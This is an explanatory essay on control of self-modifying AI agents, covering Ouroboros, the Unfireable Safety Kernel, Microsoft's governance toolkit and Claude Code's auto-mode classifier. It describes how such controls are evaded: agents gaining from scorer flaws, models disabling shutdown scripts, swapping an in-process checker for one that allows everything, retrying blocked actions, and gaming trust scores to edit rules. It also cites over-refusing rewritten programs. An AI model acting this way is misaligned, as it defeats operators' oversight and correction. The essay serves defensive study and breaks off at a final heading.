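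Across fourteen problems, 39 of 104 recorded agent runs beat the solution they started from. Eight of those 39 improved wholly or partly because of a flaw in a scorer that the operator later corrected. *Infinity Machine* credits the eventual improvement to private data combined with hard tests of the scorer, using known correct answers, planted wrong ones and an independent reviewer. In two of the four cases, the agents had described the weakness in their own reports before the operator noticed it in the scores. Reading those reports is an easy safeguard as long as agents write them candidly.

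A different fault appeared when agents wrote the scorer themselves. In the system's autonomous mode, agents choose a problem, write the scorer, search for a solution and report on it, and no human intervenes after the launch. One of three such runs looked for a smaller sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any 31 numbers in order. The best known network uses 180 comparisons, and fewer is better. The agent that set up the task gave the range of scores as 186 to 175, expecting 175 to earn the top score. The kernel gave the top score to the first number instead, so a network with v comparisons received

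(v − 175) / 11.

A poor network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, while the record scored 0.455. A network with 179 comparisons would have set a new record but scored 0.364.

Several checks missed the error. The kernel ran the scorer on examples with known answers, but it compared only the score values, not how the scores ranked the examples. An auditing agent wrote 23 files designed to fool the scorer, which rejected them all. The auditor also calculated the record's score, but it assumed the intended direction and got 0.545. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that this did not match the recorded 0.455 but did not find out why. The error did no damage, because no agent found a network with 179 comparisons. If one had, the system would have treated it as a step backwards and left it out of the report.

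The same checks did catch a serious error in another autonomous run. An agent had assumed that the record for a coding problem was 215, but a solution of size 223 was already public. The audit rejected the task before any search began.

No agent in these cases wrote to a protected file, so there was nothing for a hard deny rule on the scorer to block. Such a rule keeps the scorer as its author wrote it, including any mistakes. Some agents found faults and reported them. In a task on arranging quantum circuits, for example, two agents found that the supplied checking program crashed, worked around the problem, and told the operator.

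The operator therefore needs ways to receive such reports and test the grader. For the reversed score, the paper suggests checking that better examples receive higher scores. The setup already included networks with 186 and 180 comparisons, so this test would have exposed the error at once.

### Ouroboros: review of the text by several models

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) describes a coding agent that may rewrite far more of itself, including its core code and parts of its review process. Hope, the instance with the longest public record, had run for 161 days by 6 August 2026. It talked with about 3,600 people through channels such as Telegram, Discord and email. They could suggest changes or complain about faults, but Hope decided which changes to make.

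A change to the code goes through these steps:

1. Software runs automatic checks, for instance on version numbers and on the size of the code.
2. It takes a fingerprint of the exact text of the change.
3. A panel of several language models reads the text and judges it against a constitution, a written set of principles that also stays in the agent's working memory.
4. The software takes the fingerprint again and aborts if the text has changed in the meantime.

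The second fingerprint prevents the agent from getting approval for one text and then installing another. If too few reviewers respond, the software does not record a pass. One setting adds a reviewer that examines the whole code base, while a cheaper setting omits this step.

Because the panel judges content, the system can accept useful repairs to sensitive parts. Hope's detailed self-reviews had begun to fail because they included more material than the model could take in. Hope found the cause and rewrote the code that selects the files for review. The Infinity Machine's gate would have refused a comparable change to its own grading code. But Hope's change also gave it some influence over what its reviews would cover, and the only safeguard was that other models had read the change. Razzhigaev and colleagues concede that such reviewers can share the agent's blind spots.

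### Which of Ouroboros's protections are code

Nobody may delete or demote the constitution's five core principles. One of them requires the agent to accept shutdown, rollback and replacement by the operator, and forbids it from using its freedom to get around the review. Under a separate clause, "no agent code, prompt, or constitutional argument may delay or circumvent" the operator's emergency stop, a command called "/panic".

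This wording has the form of a hard deny rule, but a prompt alone cannot enforce any rule. The stop is reliable because the command does not go through the agent. A supervisor program, separate from the code that the agent edits, recognises the command first and ends all of the agent's processes, so the agent has no chance to argue against stopping.

The other protections vary in how much they depend on a model. According to Razzhigaev and colleagues, the division is as follows:

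| Protection | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Code in the supervisor |
| Spending limit | Code outside the agent, which its ordinary tools cannot change |
| No ordinary writes to the constitution and other governance files | Code, although one operating mode allows protected edits after review |
| Same text reviewed and installed | Code that compares fingerprints |
| Only acceptable changes pass | The judgement of several language models |
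| The agent does not try to evade review | An instruction in the constitution |

The operator selects one of three modes. "Light" blocks all edits to the agent's own code, "advanced" permits ordinary edits but protects the governance files, and "pro" also permits edits to the protected files if the reviewers approve. A hard deny rule therefore protects these files in the first two modes, while in "pro" their protection depends on a model's judgement. The paper also states that the agent cannot replace the constitution wholesale, but does not explain how that ban applies in "pro" mode.

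The review code is in the repository that the agent edits, so one wrongly approved change could weaken every later review. The Infinity Machine avoids this by keeping its gate in the kernel, and Dobrin and Chmiel go further by running theirs as a separate process that authorises changes.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also treat a switch to another provider's model as a configuration change that needs an audit, and they let the operator control it through a private channel. By changing one line in a settings file, an agent might become more capable or less inclined to refuse harmful requests. In the Infinity Machine, the kernel controls model selection.

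### What Ouroboros reported

By August, Hope's code had received 1,085 commits, 94.2% of them written by the agent itself. The review panel had recently been blocking 63.5% of attempts. A rate that high suggests that the panel does not approve changes automatically, but Razzhigaev and colleagues do not report how many of the blocked changes were harmful or how many harmful ones the panel approved.

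Razzhigaev and colleagues record no case in which the agent resisted a shutdown, but one incident showed why the means of stopping it should be outside the agent. Almost all the files in a working copy had disappeared before anyone had saved the changes, and the system's rescue mechanism activated before the operator could reset it. The mechanism protected useful work in this case, but a routine that preserves the agent's state could also obstruct an operator who wants to delete that state. They therefore argue that the supervisor must keep the power to halt or replace the agent whatever such routines do.

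Ouroboros also scored 86.97% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks. Razzhigaev and colleagues then found that one success came from an unintended shortcut, and removing it lowered the score to 86.74%. They report this as the best result on that benchmark. They froze the code and switched off self-modification for the benchmark tests, so the scores do not measure how safely the system changes itself. All of the benchmark figures and the figures for Hope come from the team that built Ouroboros.

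### Unsafe behaviour that survives a refusal

A protected core leaves the rest of the system open to change. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found that harmful changes can arise in code and prompts that self-modifying agents are allowed to edit, though not in every case they tried. Whether such changes last depends on what the system does once its tests detect them.

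Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using small programs that decide whether an action is authorised. Language models rewrote the programs over many generations to make them more efficient, while separate software recorded what the programs did. A program that refused everything could not pass as safe and correct, because the tests also included requests it should grant.

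In one of their examples, the original program checks the user's current permission before every action. A more efficient version stores the result and checks again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. This works until the service introduces delegated permissions. A user can then lose access because the person who granted it has lost theirs, without the token's version number changing. The more efficient program then keeps taking actions that are no longer authorised.

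The researchers ran 72 such histories, 24 with each of three models, and introduced a new dependency of this kind after four generations. Under the new conditions, 22 of the 24 programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe, although all of them had passed every earlier test. The programs from Qwen3 Coder remained correct, while those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to refuse permitted work. The original, unoptimised programs still worked correctly.

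A further experiment used 48 histories and the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for choosing parents and updating the archive. When the system ranked programs by their old scores, it kept selecting unsafe ones through the hundredth round in 22 histories, even though the archive in each already contained a correct program. Repeating the tests under current conditions before each selection led to a fully correct choice in all 48 histories. On combinations of events that the regular tests did not cover, 6 of the 48 choices were still unsafe.

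Which program gets the new tests also affects safety. When the researchers retested only the program that the next edit would start from, 22 of the 72 programs in use were unsafe at the end. When they retested the program about to run, none were unsafe, at least on the regular tests.

Refusing a change can also leave a failure in place. A common rule is to test the current program alongside its proposed replacements and select the best one that passes. If none pass, the rule keeps the current program, even though it has failed too. In 14 comparisons where the current program and both replacements had failed, this rule never restored safety, while returning to the original program, which was correct, restored it every time.

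The Infinity Machine's gate also keeps the current version running when it rejects an edit. If that version has become unsafe and the only proposed repair touches a kernel file, the gate will reject the repair and the unsafe version will keep running. A hard deny rule like this therefore needs a second rule for what runs after a rejection. Zhang and colleagues recommend going back to an earlier version that passes the current tests, or pausing if there is none. Having passed the old tests is not enough, because some programs that did so failed the new ones.

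The next repair attempt can also start from the original program instead of the failed code. Six generations of editing the failed code left 14 of 42 failed programs unsafe, while editing the original program left one of the same 42 unsafe. The size of the difference varied between models, and Devstral 2 repaired its programs from either starting point.

Optimisation still helped under these precautions. In the main study, programs under full testing, or under rollback to a passing version, ended fully correct and cost on average over 43% less to run than the originals. That figure excludes the cost of the tests, which can exceed the saving if a program runs only a few times. The experiments also began with correct programs, used editing models that did not themselves change, and relied on correct tests. Real systems may not have correct tests, as the reversed score in the Infinity Machine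 shows.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a guard that blocks unauthorised actions when a program attempts them, no matter how the program has evolved. The guard prevented the unauthorised effects, but some programs had also stopped doing permitted work, and the guard could not make them resume it.

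## The Unfireable Safety Kernel: a separate process that authorises changes

In Ouroboros, the agent can edit the code that reviews its changes. In June 2026, Dobrin and Chmiel of ARYA Labs published a design that moves the check out of the AI system. Their Unfireable Safety Kernel is a separate program, written in Rust, that must authorise an action before it takes effect.

Dobrin and Chmiel start from the premise that a program can easily interfere with a check that runs in the same process, because the two share memory. Python lets running code replace a loaded module, so an agent that can execute Python next to its own guardrail can swap the checking function for one that always returns "allow". The operator's rules remain unchanged on disk, but nothing consults them. An operator could block this trick, but Dobrin and Chmiel expect others to keep appearing because they attribute the problem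 to where the check runs rather than to a bug in it.

An AI system can disable its own controls without an attacker. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* cites experiments by Palisade Research in which reasoning models disabled a shutdown script, sometimes even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The paper calls any AI system with enough access to its own runtime to do this "escapable". This includes coding agents that run the code they write and systems that modify themselves.

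### Four properties

Dobrin and Chmiel require four properties of a control, each of which closes a particular way around it:

1. The control runs in its own process. The AI system can send it requests but cannot write to its code, configuration or stored data, so it cannot swap out the checking function.
2. The control sits on the only path to the action and decides before the action happens. An agent then has no way to get the result without asking.
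3. The control fails closed for each request and for the whole system. A missing, unreadable or wrongly signed answer counts as a refusal, and the AI system itself will not start without a working kernel.
4. Every permitted action leaves signed evidence that outsiders can check, under a key that the kernel does not hold. If someone takes over the kernel and makes it approve everything, the evidence will no longer match the policy.

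Process separation and the only-path requirement restate two of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. The paper's list omits his requirement that the monitor be small enough to verify, although the paper offers proofs for one part of the kernel. The requirements about failing closed and signed evidence address cases where the control itself has failed or been taken over.

Dobrin and Chmiel's contribution is to require all four properties together for AI agents. They do not claim that any single property is new. The signed evidence, for example, follows Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that exposes wrongly issued website certificates.

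### One proposed change, from request to verdict

ARYA Labs built the kernel for a system that it runs in production, a world model (a program that models how its surroundings behave) whose research loop changes its own components. Suppose that this loop proposes to loosen a limit in its policy because the limit slows down its experiments. The request has to get through four checkpoints before the kernel rules on it:

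1. The web server in front of the application asks for authorisation. This catches requests that would otherwise bypass the application, for instance through a debugging port that somebody left open.
2. Middleware, the code that every request crosses on its way to the function that handles it, asks again. This is the main point of enforcement.
3. A hook at the place where the application calls each tool catches mistakes in the set-up of a single handler.
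4. The client library that contacts the kernel contains a circuit breaker. After repeated failures the breaker refuses requests at once instead of waiting for a kernel that does not answer.

The proposal needs approval from all four checkpoints and the kernel. The policy is part of the protected core, along with the kernel, the self-modification checkpoint and the settings for how much the system may do without a human. The request has no operator token, so the kernel refuses it with the reason code "safety_critical_core_requires_attestation". It does not check whether the looser limit would be safe or whether the experiments are slow.

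For a change to an ordinary module, the kernel would have returned a signed permission with an expiry time and a single-use number, so someone who copied the permission could not reuse it for a later change.

An agent might also try to widen what the kernel accepts. Dobrin and Chmiel fix the kernel's enforcement routes at compile time, so adding one requires building and installing a new version, which only the operator can do. Some policy still has to change while the system runs, such as the list of modules a worker process may import. A helper process handles those changes and restricts who may make them and how large they can be. An empty list of patterns means "allow everything for this path", so the helper treats emptying the list as a privileged operation.

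Two further checks look for gaps in the installation. The build fails if a checkpoint is missing, and a background program searches for permitted actions that did not go through every required checkpoint.

### The operator's token and the kill switch

The kernel's rule for the core ignores content and justification but not authority:

| Target | Operator's token | Kill switch off | Kill switch on |
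|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary module | Not needed | Permit | Refuse |
| Protected core | Missing or forged | Refuse | Refuse |
| Protected core | Genuine | Permit | Refuse |

The operator engages the kill switch by setting the system's ceiling for autonomous action to zero. The kernel then refuses every self-modification.

Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let people halt and correct it. Some researchers have tried to achieve it through the system's incentives, for example by making an AI uncertain enough about human preferences that it defers to a person who tries to switch it off. Dobrin and Chmiel want the halt to work even if the system's incentives favour resisting it.

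The token also creates a risk, because an operator who signs a harmful change can open the core and the kernel will not block it. The signed evidence lets others discover the misuse afterwards. Requiring several people to sign would help to prevent it, but ARYA Labs has only a prototype of such a scheme. The kill switch gives partial protection, since a stolen signing key cannot be used to change the core while the switch is on, provided that the thief cannot turn it off.

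Dobrin and Chmiel object to a March 2026 draft internet standard that would authorise agents' actions through OAuth, the method by which people let one app act for them on another service. Under OAuth, the app holds the credential, so an agent in the app's place would hold the credential for its own actions and decide when to use it. With the kernel, the operator keeps the private key.

### The containment test

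ARYA Labs tested the kernel on a copy of its production system, because letting an agent try to escape from the real one would have put confidential data at risk. The company built an adversary that aimed to rewrite the protected core, and let it submit self-modifications with full autonomy. The adversary mixed its attempts on the core with harmless changes to other modules.

Of 1,000 proposed changes, the kernel refused all 704 that targeted the core and permitted the other 296. With the kill switch on, the adversary proposed 300 more changes, and the kernel refused them all, including 91 harmless ones.

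The permitted changes matter to this result because a kernel that refused everything would also have stopped all 704 attempts. The refusals under the kill switch show that the switch halts all of the system's self-modification, not only attempts to escape.

In a separate campaign, ARYA Labs sent 6,240 authorisation requests without a successful bypass. The compiled kernel answered 6,038 inside the full application. The other 202 went to simpler set-ups, with 100 sent to the decision function alone and 102 to a clean virtual machine.

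The test was harsher than ordinary use in one respect, because the production loop, left alone, proposes about ten changes and stops. But the kernel's developers also built the adversary, the copy and the record of the results. Anyone can download the code and rerun the proofs and the smaller tests, but the containment figures come from the larger system's records. Dobrin and Chmiel had not commissioned an outside red team (a group hired to attack the system), and no independent test of the kernel appears to have been published by early October 2026.

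They also did not confirm that permitted changes persisted, so the figure of 296 counts favourable verdicts, and some of those changes may never have taken lasting effect. Nor does the figure measure the quality of the changes. Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, concluded that a kernel can rigorously guarantee the absence of certain faults of commission, meaning harmful things that a system does. Any such guarantee might not cover a permitted change that quietly makes the world model less accurate.

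A larger limitation is that all 1,000 attempts were requests to the kernel. The experiment therefore did not test whether an agent could write to the core without sending a request, which the only-path requirement is supposed to prevent.

### What zero escapes in 704 attempts can show

Statisticians have a rough rule for a run of trials without a single failure. Let p be the chance that any one attempt succeeds, and suppose that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. The chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

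(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

This is the rule of three, which for n = 704 gives 3/704, or about 0.43%. At an escape rate of 0.5%, the test would probably have produced at least one escape, but at 0.1% it could easily have produced none.

Even that bound is not very reassuring for an agent that acts quickly. At a rate of 0.43%, an agent making 1,000 attempts has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Operators would want a far lower rate, and 704 trials are too few to establish one.

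The rule of three's assumptions also fit badly here. The kernel follows fixed rules, so if it refuses one kind of request once, it will normally refuse that kind again under the same conditions. Repeating the request a hundred times therefore adds little evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on how many different kinds of attack the adversary tried, which the rule of three doesn't take into account.

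The bound gives no information about attacks that nobody tried. If one untested method worked every time, the test would still have recorded zero escapes in 704 attempts, and an agent that discovered the method would succeed on the first try. Dobrin and Chmiel accept this, describing the result as evidence of robustness against the tested kinds of attack, not as proof that the list is complete.

### What Z3 and Kani proved

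A proof can cover cases that no test has tried, and the paper reports two proofs about failing closed. The first used Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. Dobrin and Chmiel wrote a simplified model of the gate and stated the following for every state σ of that model:

if gate_ok(σ) and fail_closed_config(σ), then allow(σ) and not transport_error(σ).

In the model, a gate set to fail closed lets an action through only if the answer was "allow" and the connection had not failed. Z3 proved this by searching for a counterexample and establishing that none exists.

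The condition about the settings is essential because the theorem does not cover a gate configured to fail open, and Z3 also confirmed that the model includes such a configuration. The proof is about a model, so the real code could still contain mistakes.

For that reason, Dobrin and Chmiel used Kani, a tool that checks Rust code for every possible input within set limits. They applied it to the function in the circuit breaker that decides whether a request may go ahead. The function has three inputs: the state of the breaker, whether a waiting period has ended, and whether a trial request is already under way. The breaker has three states:

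- Closed is the normal state, in which requests go ahead.
- Open is the state after repeated failures. The function refuses until the waiting period has ended.
- Half-open is the state in which the breaker tries the kernel again. The function allows one trial request and refuses any other until that one finishes.

Three states and two yes-or-no inputs give 12 combinations. Kani confirmed that the function refuses in the four where it should. In two of these, the breaker is open and the waiting period has not ended. In the other two, it is half-open and a trial request is under way. The shipped breaker calls this same function, so the proof applies to the code that runs, not to a copy.

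This is a smaller result than the paper's phrase "the production Rust decision function" may suggest. The function decides what to do about a kernel that may be unavailable, not whether a target belongs to the core or whether a token is genuine. The project also includes an ordinary test that runs through the 12 combinations.

Dobrin and Chmiel state that they tested, but did not prove, the code that signs and verifies tokens and the code that evaluates policy. The hard deny rule, which requires a genuine token for a change to the core, depends on this code. More than eighty test functions cover the kernel and its companion programs.

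When the developers translated the kernel from Python into Rust, their tests missed some differences between the two versions. Before the switch, both versions gave identical output for 1,000 sample requests, except in fields that had to differ, such as times. After the switch, a daily comparison against the live system found nine differences that an earlier check on a sample had missed, including some in the kernel's decisions. The developers investigated each one.

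The proved function also doesn't check whether its inputs are accurate. Dobrin and Chmiel leave open whether the breaker's information about the kernel's reachability stays accurate under heavy load.

### The criticism of in-process toolkits, and Microsoft's own account

Most products that control agents put the check where the kernel's designers say it should not be. The best-known example in the paper is the Agent Governance Toolkit, free software that checks each action against written policy before the action runs. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) explains that the toolkit attaches at the points where popular agent frameworks already accept extra code. A developer can add it with a few lines of configuration, without rewriting the agent.

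Dobrin and Chmiel object that such a check works only when the agent's software calls it. A developer can forget to attach it to a tool, and a compromised agent may find a way around the call. They make the same objection to Galileo Agent Control, a similar product. Galileo's launch material described an agent that got past an output check by carrying out the action through a different tool.

Galileo had a good reason to work inside the process, however, because its software can then inspect every step of the agent's work, including steps that never reach an outside gate. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that these products can express much richer policies than their kernel, and they suggest letting the kernel enforce policies written with them.

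*AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes a rival design, supports the criticism. It warns that a compromised agent could alter the toolkit's policy data or skip its checks, because the agent and the toolkit share an address space. It proposes a separate kernel that controls the only interfaces through which agents reach models, tools and storage. Both critics are promoting an alternative, but Microsoft's documentation confirms their main point. *Architecture* states that the toolkit's "enforcement boundary is the Python interpreter" and that its operating-system vocabulary is a metaphor.

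For high-security uses, Microsoft recommends running each agent, along with the toolkit, in its own container (an isolated environment on the host). This protects programs outside the container from the agent, but leaves the toolkit exposed because it runs in the same container as the agent.

Not every installation runs the policy engine in-process, though. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, by a Microsoft employee who posts as mosiddi (2026), describes running it as a sidecar, a second container beside the agent's. The check then runs in its own process, but the agent's software must still request it. Microsoft's *Securing OpenClaw with the Agent Governance Toolkit* warns that, for the autonomous agent OpenClaw, the developer's own code has to call the sidecar before each tool runs. Automatic interception is planned.

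The toolkit partly fails closed, which is better than the paper's comparison chart suggests. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit refuses an action if an error occurs while it is evaluating a policy. But if no policies are loaded, it allows everything by default. In Microsoft's example, a developer installs the toolkit and forgets the policy files, and the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". The kernel's special treatment of an empty pattern list guards against a similar mistake. Microsoft's remedy is a strict mode, in which the toolkit refuses any action that no rule allows.

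The two designs also differ on who may change the rules. Under the Unfireable Safety Kernel, a good record does not let an agent change the core. The toolkit gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1,000, based partly on how well the agent has complied with policy. In the scheme that mosiddi describes, an agent with a score of 900 or more gets full system access and can modify policies, though operators can change these thresholds. With the thresholds as described, an agent could gain the ability to change its own rules by behaving well, even if it behaved well only for that purpose.

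Microsoft has since added a common format for policies, the Agent Control Specification. It defines eight points, from start-up to shutdown, at which software can check an agent, and it fails closed if policy processing fails. Microsoft explains that the program running the agent must still supply the facts and apply the verdict. The specification therefore does not by itself put the check out of the agent's reach.

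Moving the check into another process makes it slower. Microsoft reports that evaluating a policy takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, but that covers only the evaluation of the rules, while the figures for Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel include the exchange between processes. In a controlled comparison with 20 simultaneous requests, the slowest 1% of requests to the kernel took about 497 milliseconds or longer, against 920 for the older Python version. In a separate check on the production host, the kernel met a limit of 10 milliseconds.

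*Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, reports that an independent analysis of the toolkit's code listed 15 ways to bypass it. Rubinlake found no production deployments to cite and advises a limited trial. There is no comparable list of bypasses for the Unfireable Safety Kernel, but that may be only because fewer people have looked for them.

### Whether the kernel is on the only path

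The strongest claim for the kernel is that an agent cannot choose whether to consult it, but whether that is true depends on the installation. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation gateway on a separate machine, concedes that an agent that has been taken over and still has its built-in tools can act without contacting the gateway. Measures against this exist, but the gateway cannot guarantee them by itself.

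Dobrin and Chmiel criticise another Microsoft design, the Authorization Fabric, on similar grounds. Its decision service runs outside the agent, and Microsoft tells developers to leave no route to a tool that avoids the service. Dobrin and Chmiel call this an instruction, not a structural guarantee. Their own guarantee also depends on correct deployment, although the build check and the background search for unchecked actions give an operator more help to get that right.

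Some of the kernel's checkpoints may also be within an agent's reach, because the middleware, the tool hook and the client library are parts of the application. If an agent can alter that code while it runs, the paper's own argument about shared memory applies to these checkpoints. The function that Kani checked is in the client library, so the proof is useful only while the agent cannot replace that library. The kernel refused the adversary's request to rewrite the checkpoint for self-modification, but this again tested only how the kernel responds to a request.

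An operator can test the other route by giving the agent a shell and having it try to write to the policy without asking. If the write succeeds, the operator has to deny the agent's account write access to the core or confine the agent in a sandbox. Both measures work whether or not the model complies, and Li and colleagues ask the same of the external monitors they recommend. Dobrin and Chmiel recommend using a sandbox with the kernel, so that the kernel controls which actions may proceed and the sandbox limits what they can affect.

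## Claude Code: fixed deny rules beside a classifier that reads intent

Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel refuses every change to the protected core unless the operator signs it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also has rules that apply whatever reason is given, but it sends most other risky actions to a classifier that takes the user's request into account.

Anthropic keeps a log of incidents the classifier is meant to prevent. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a production database. Each agent was working on the user's task but took a step the user had not intended. Rules against deleting branches and altering databases would have prevented two of these incidents, but developers routinely need to do both.

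### The order of decision

In auto mode, the classifier takes over most of the approvals that a user would otherwise give by hand. Claude Code then puts each action through three steps and stops at the first one that settles it:

1. The program compares the action with its permission rules. It checks the `permissions.deny` rules first, then rules that require a question to the user, then rules that allow.
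2. It approves most file reading and most edits inside the project folder, but not edits to certain protected files.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier.

Anthropic points out that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules, so nothing in the conversation can change their outcome. A deny rule overrides an allow rule even when the allow rule is more specific. For example, if an operator denies all commands of a cloud provider's tool, an allow rule for its harmless file-listing command has no effect. Deny rules also apply in the mode that skips permission prompts.

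An administrator can place the rules in managed settings, which user and project settings cannot override. A rule that a developer writes on a private machine is weaker, because without managed settings or a company-plan login, an add-on the user has installed can approve an action that the rule blocks.

The classifier works from its own four tiers, which Anthropic ranks as follows:

- `hard_deny` entries block an action whatever the user wants. The built-in entry covers data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets to an outside destination.
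- `soft_deny` entries block an action unless one of the next two tiers lifts the block. Most built-in rules are of this kind, including those on production deployments.
- `allow` entries are exceptions to the soft blocks.
- Explicit user intent lifts any soft block that remains.

If the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code denies the action, so this step fails closed.

### One force-push under three messages

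Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code, normally rejects an upload that would discard work on the server. A force-push overrides that check and replaces the server's copy of a branch. Suppose an agent has tidied the history of a branch called "fix-login" and proposes to force-push it. This may be what the user wants, or it may erase work a colleague added an hour ago.

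The table follows the proposal through every tier under default settings, with no permission rule about pushing:

| Tier | "Clean up the repo" | "You can force-push" | "Force-push fix-login" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | No match | No match | No match |
| Automatic approval | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| `hard_deny` | No match | No match | No match |
| `soft_deny` | Match | Match | Match |
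| `allow` | No exception | No exception | No exception |
| User intent | Too general | Names no branch | Names action and branch |
| Result | Blocked | Blocked | Runs |

The middle column reflects a strict reading of consent. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the product's documentation, requires the user to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch. Naming only the action has no effect. The third message normally covers a single force-push and doesn't switch off the other rules, so the classifier should still block the upload if the commits contain a password.

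The operator can change all three results. An `allow` entry for force-pushes to the agent's own branches lets the push through with any of the messages. A `hard_deny` entry against force-pushing should make the classifier block it every time. A matching `permissions.deny` rule makes Claude Code refuse before the classifier receives anything, even if the user has a good reason and names the branch.

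A user can also tighten the limits in conversation by writing "don't push". The classifier then blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow, but it has to find the instruction in the conversation at every check. The instruction may disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic therefore advises anyone who wants a hard guarantee to add a deny rule.

### Unconditional rank and reliable enforcement

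A `hard_deny` entry always takes precedence when it applies, but a language model decides whether it applies. The model sometimes gets this wrong, so enforcement is probabilistic.

With `permissions.deny`, ordinary code compares the action with a pattern, so the same action under the same rules always gets the same answer. But a rule about shell commands covers only the forms of a command that it names, and Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

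In the notation d(a, c, j), a `permissions.deny` rule exactly meets the condition for a hard deny rule, but the action *a* it matches is often just one way of writing a command. A `hard_deny` entry can name the effect the operator fears, such as "overwrites shared history", but the classifier refuses actions in that class only with a probability below 1.

An operator can use both. Suppose that a fixed rule matches a share f of the attempts at some forbidden action, and that the classifier misses a share m of the rest. The share that gets through both is

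(1 − f) × m.

If f is 0.9 and m is 0.1, one attempt in a hundred succeeds. The true figure could be higher, because attempts in an unusual form may also be harder for the classifier to recognise.

The `hard_deny` setting also covers less than its name implies. It applies only in auto mode, and a user can leave auto mode and run the action with ordinary approval. It also applies only to actions that reach the classifier. A narrow allow rule among the permission rules can approve a command at the first step, before it gets there. Operators can prevent most of these bypasses with a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, though this delays each command.

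Neither mechanism checks what a command does before allowing or blocking it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine clean-up command whose effect depends on a file in the project. It deletes temporary files in one project but the source code and the project's history in another. An approver that receives only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

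Their system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records which files it changed and which connections it attempted. A language model compares those effects with the user's task, and Caper either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. On tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside a tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode, but Wu and colleagues ran it with a classifier model from another company, so its result does not measure Anthropic's service. Caper has to disable the network during the trial run because it cannot take back data that has already left the machine.

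### What the classifier does not receive

Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages from the classifier because the agent could use them to argue its case. It also withholds the results of the agent's tools, such as the contents of files and web pages, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. An attacker who hides text in a web page may fool the agent, but the text never reaches the classifier.

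The classifier can usually work without the missing material. For example, a file might contain an instruction to send the project's passwords to some address for "validation", and the agent might try to follow it. The classifier's input doesn't include the file, but the classifier can still detect that the user never asked for passwords to be sent to an outside address.

The missing results sometimes matter. If the agent proposes to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation to get better protection against planted instructions.

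The classifier performed worse on the set of real overeager actions when Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and the tool results. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the verdict. It did not publish the size of the drop.

A version that received only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, let through the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things the user had plainly requested. This version comes closest to the content-blind kernels described earlier, which also lack information about consent and have the same drawback.

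When one agent delegates a task to another, the classifier monitoring the second agent would treat that task as a user's request. The first agent could therefore pass off its own idea as the user's order. To prevent this, the classifier also checks the task at the moment of delegation, when the record still shows which agent proposed it.

The classifier has since begun to receive some information again. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also receives CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that developers keep with a project. Other contributors can often edit that file, so text from people other than the user can influence the verdict. Anthropic guards against a similar problem with the classifier's settings by not accepting them from files inside the project. Otherwise,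 a downloaded project could include its own exceptions.

### The evaluation of March 2026

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage considers the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured the errors of the first stage alone and of the two together:

| Test set | Number of actions | Error | First stage | Both stages |
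|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions from employees' real sessions | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic exfiltration attempts | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The classifier's second stage uses reasoning, which removes most false alarms but also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage would have blocked. In 10,000 harmless calls, it reduces wrong blocks from about 850 to 40. In 1,000 exfiltration attempts, it raises misses from 18 to 57.

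The 52 overeager actions are the most realistic test of danger, but also the smallest. The 17% miss rate represents nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it omits overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to detect.

Dangerous actions are rare, so most blocks can be false alarms even when the false-alarm rate is low. If ten calls in every 10,000 were dangerous, the classifier would block about eight of them along with some 40 harmless ones. A block therefore does not end the session. The agent learns that the action was blocked, and Anthropic instructs it to look for a safer way and not to work around the block.

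Allowing the agent to continue also lets it try again. If each of three attempts had an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be about 43%. The real figure is probably lower, because similar attempts are likely to get similar verdicts. A fixed rule blocks every attempt it matches.

Auto mode pauses and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In March, unattended runs ended at that point. Anthropic now lets them continue with the action still blocked, so the limit no longer caps how many attempts they can make.

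### Misread consent

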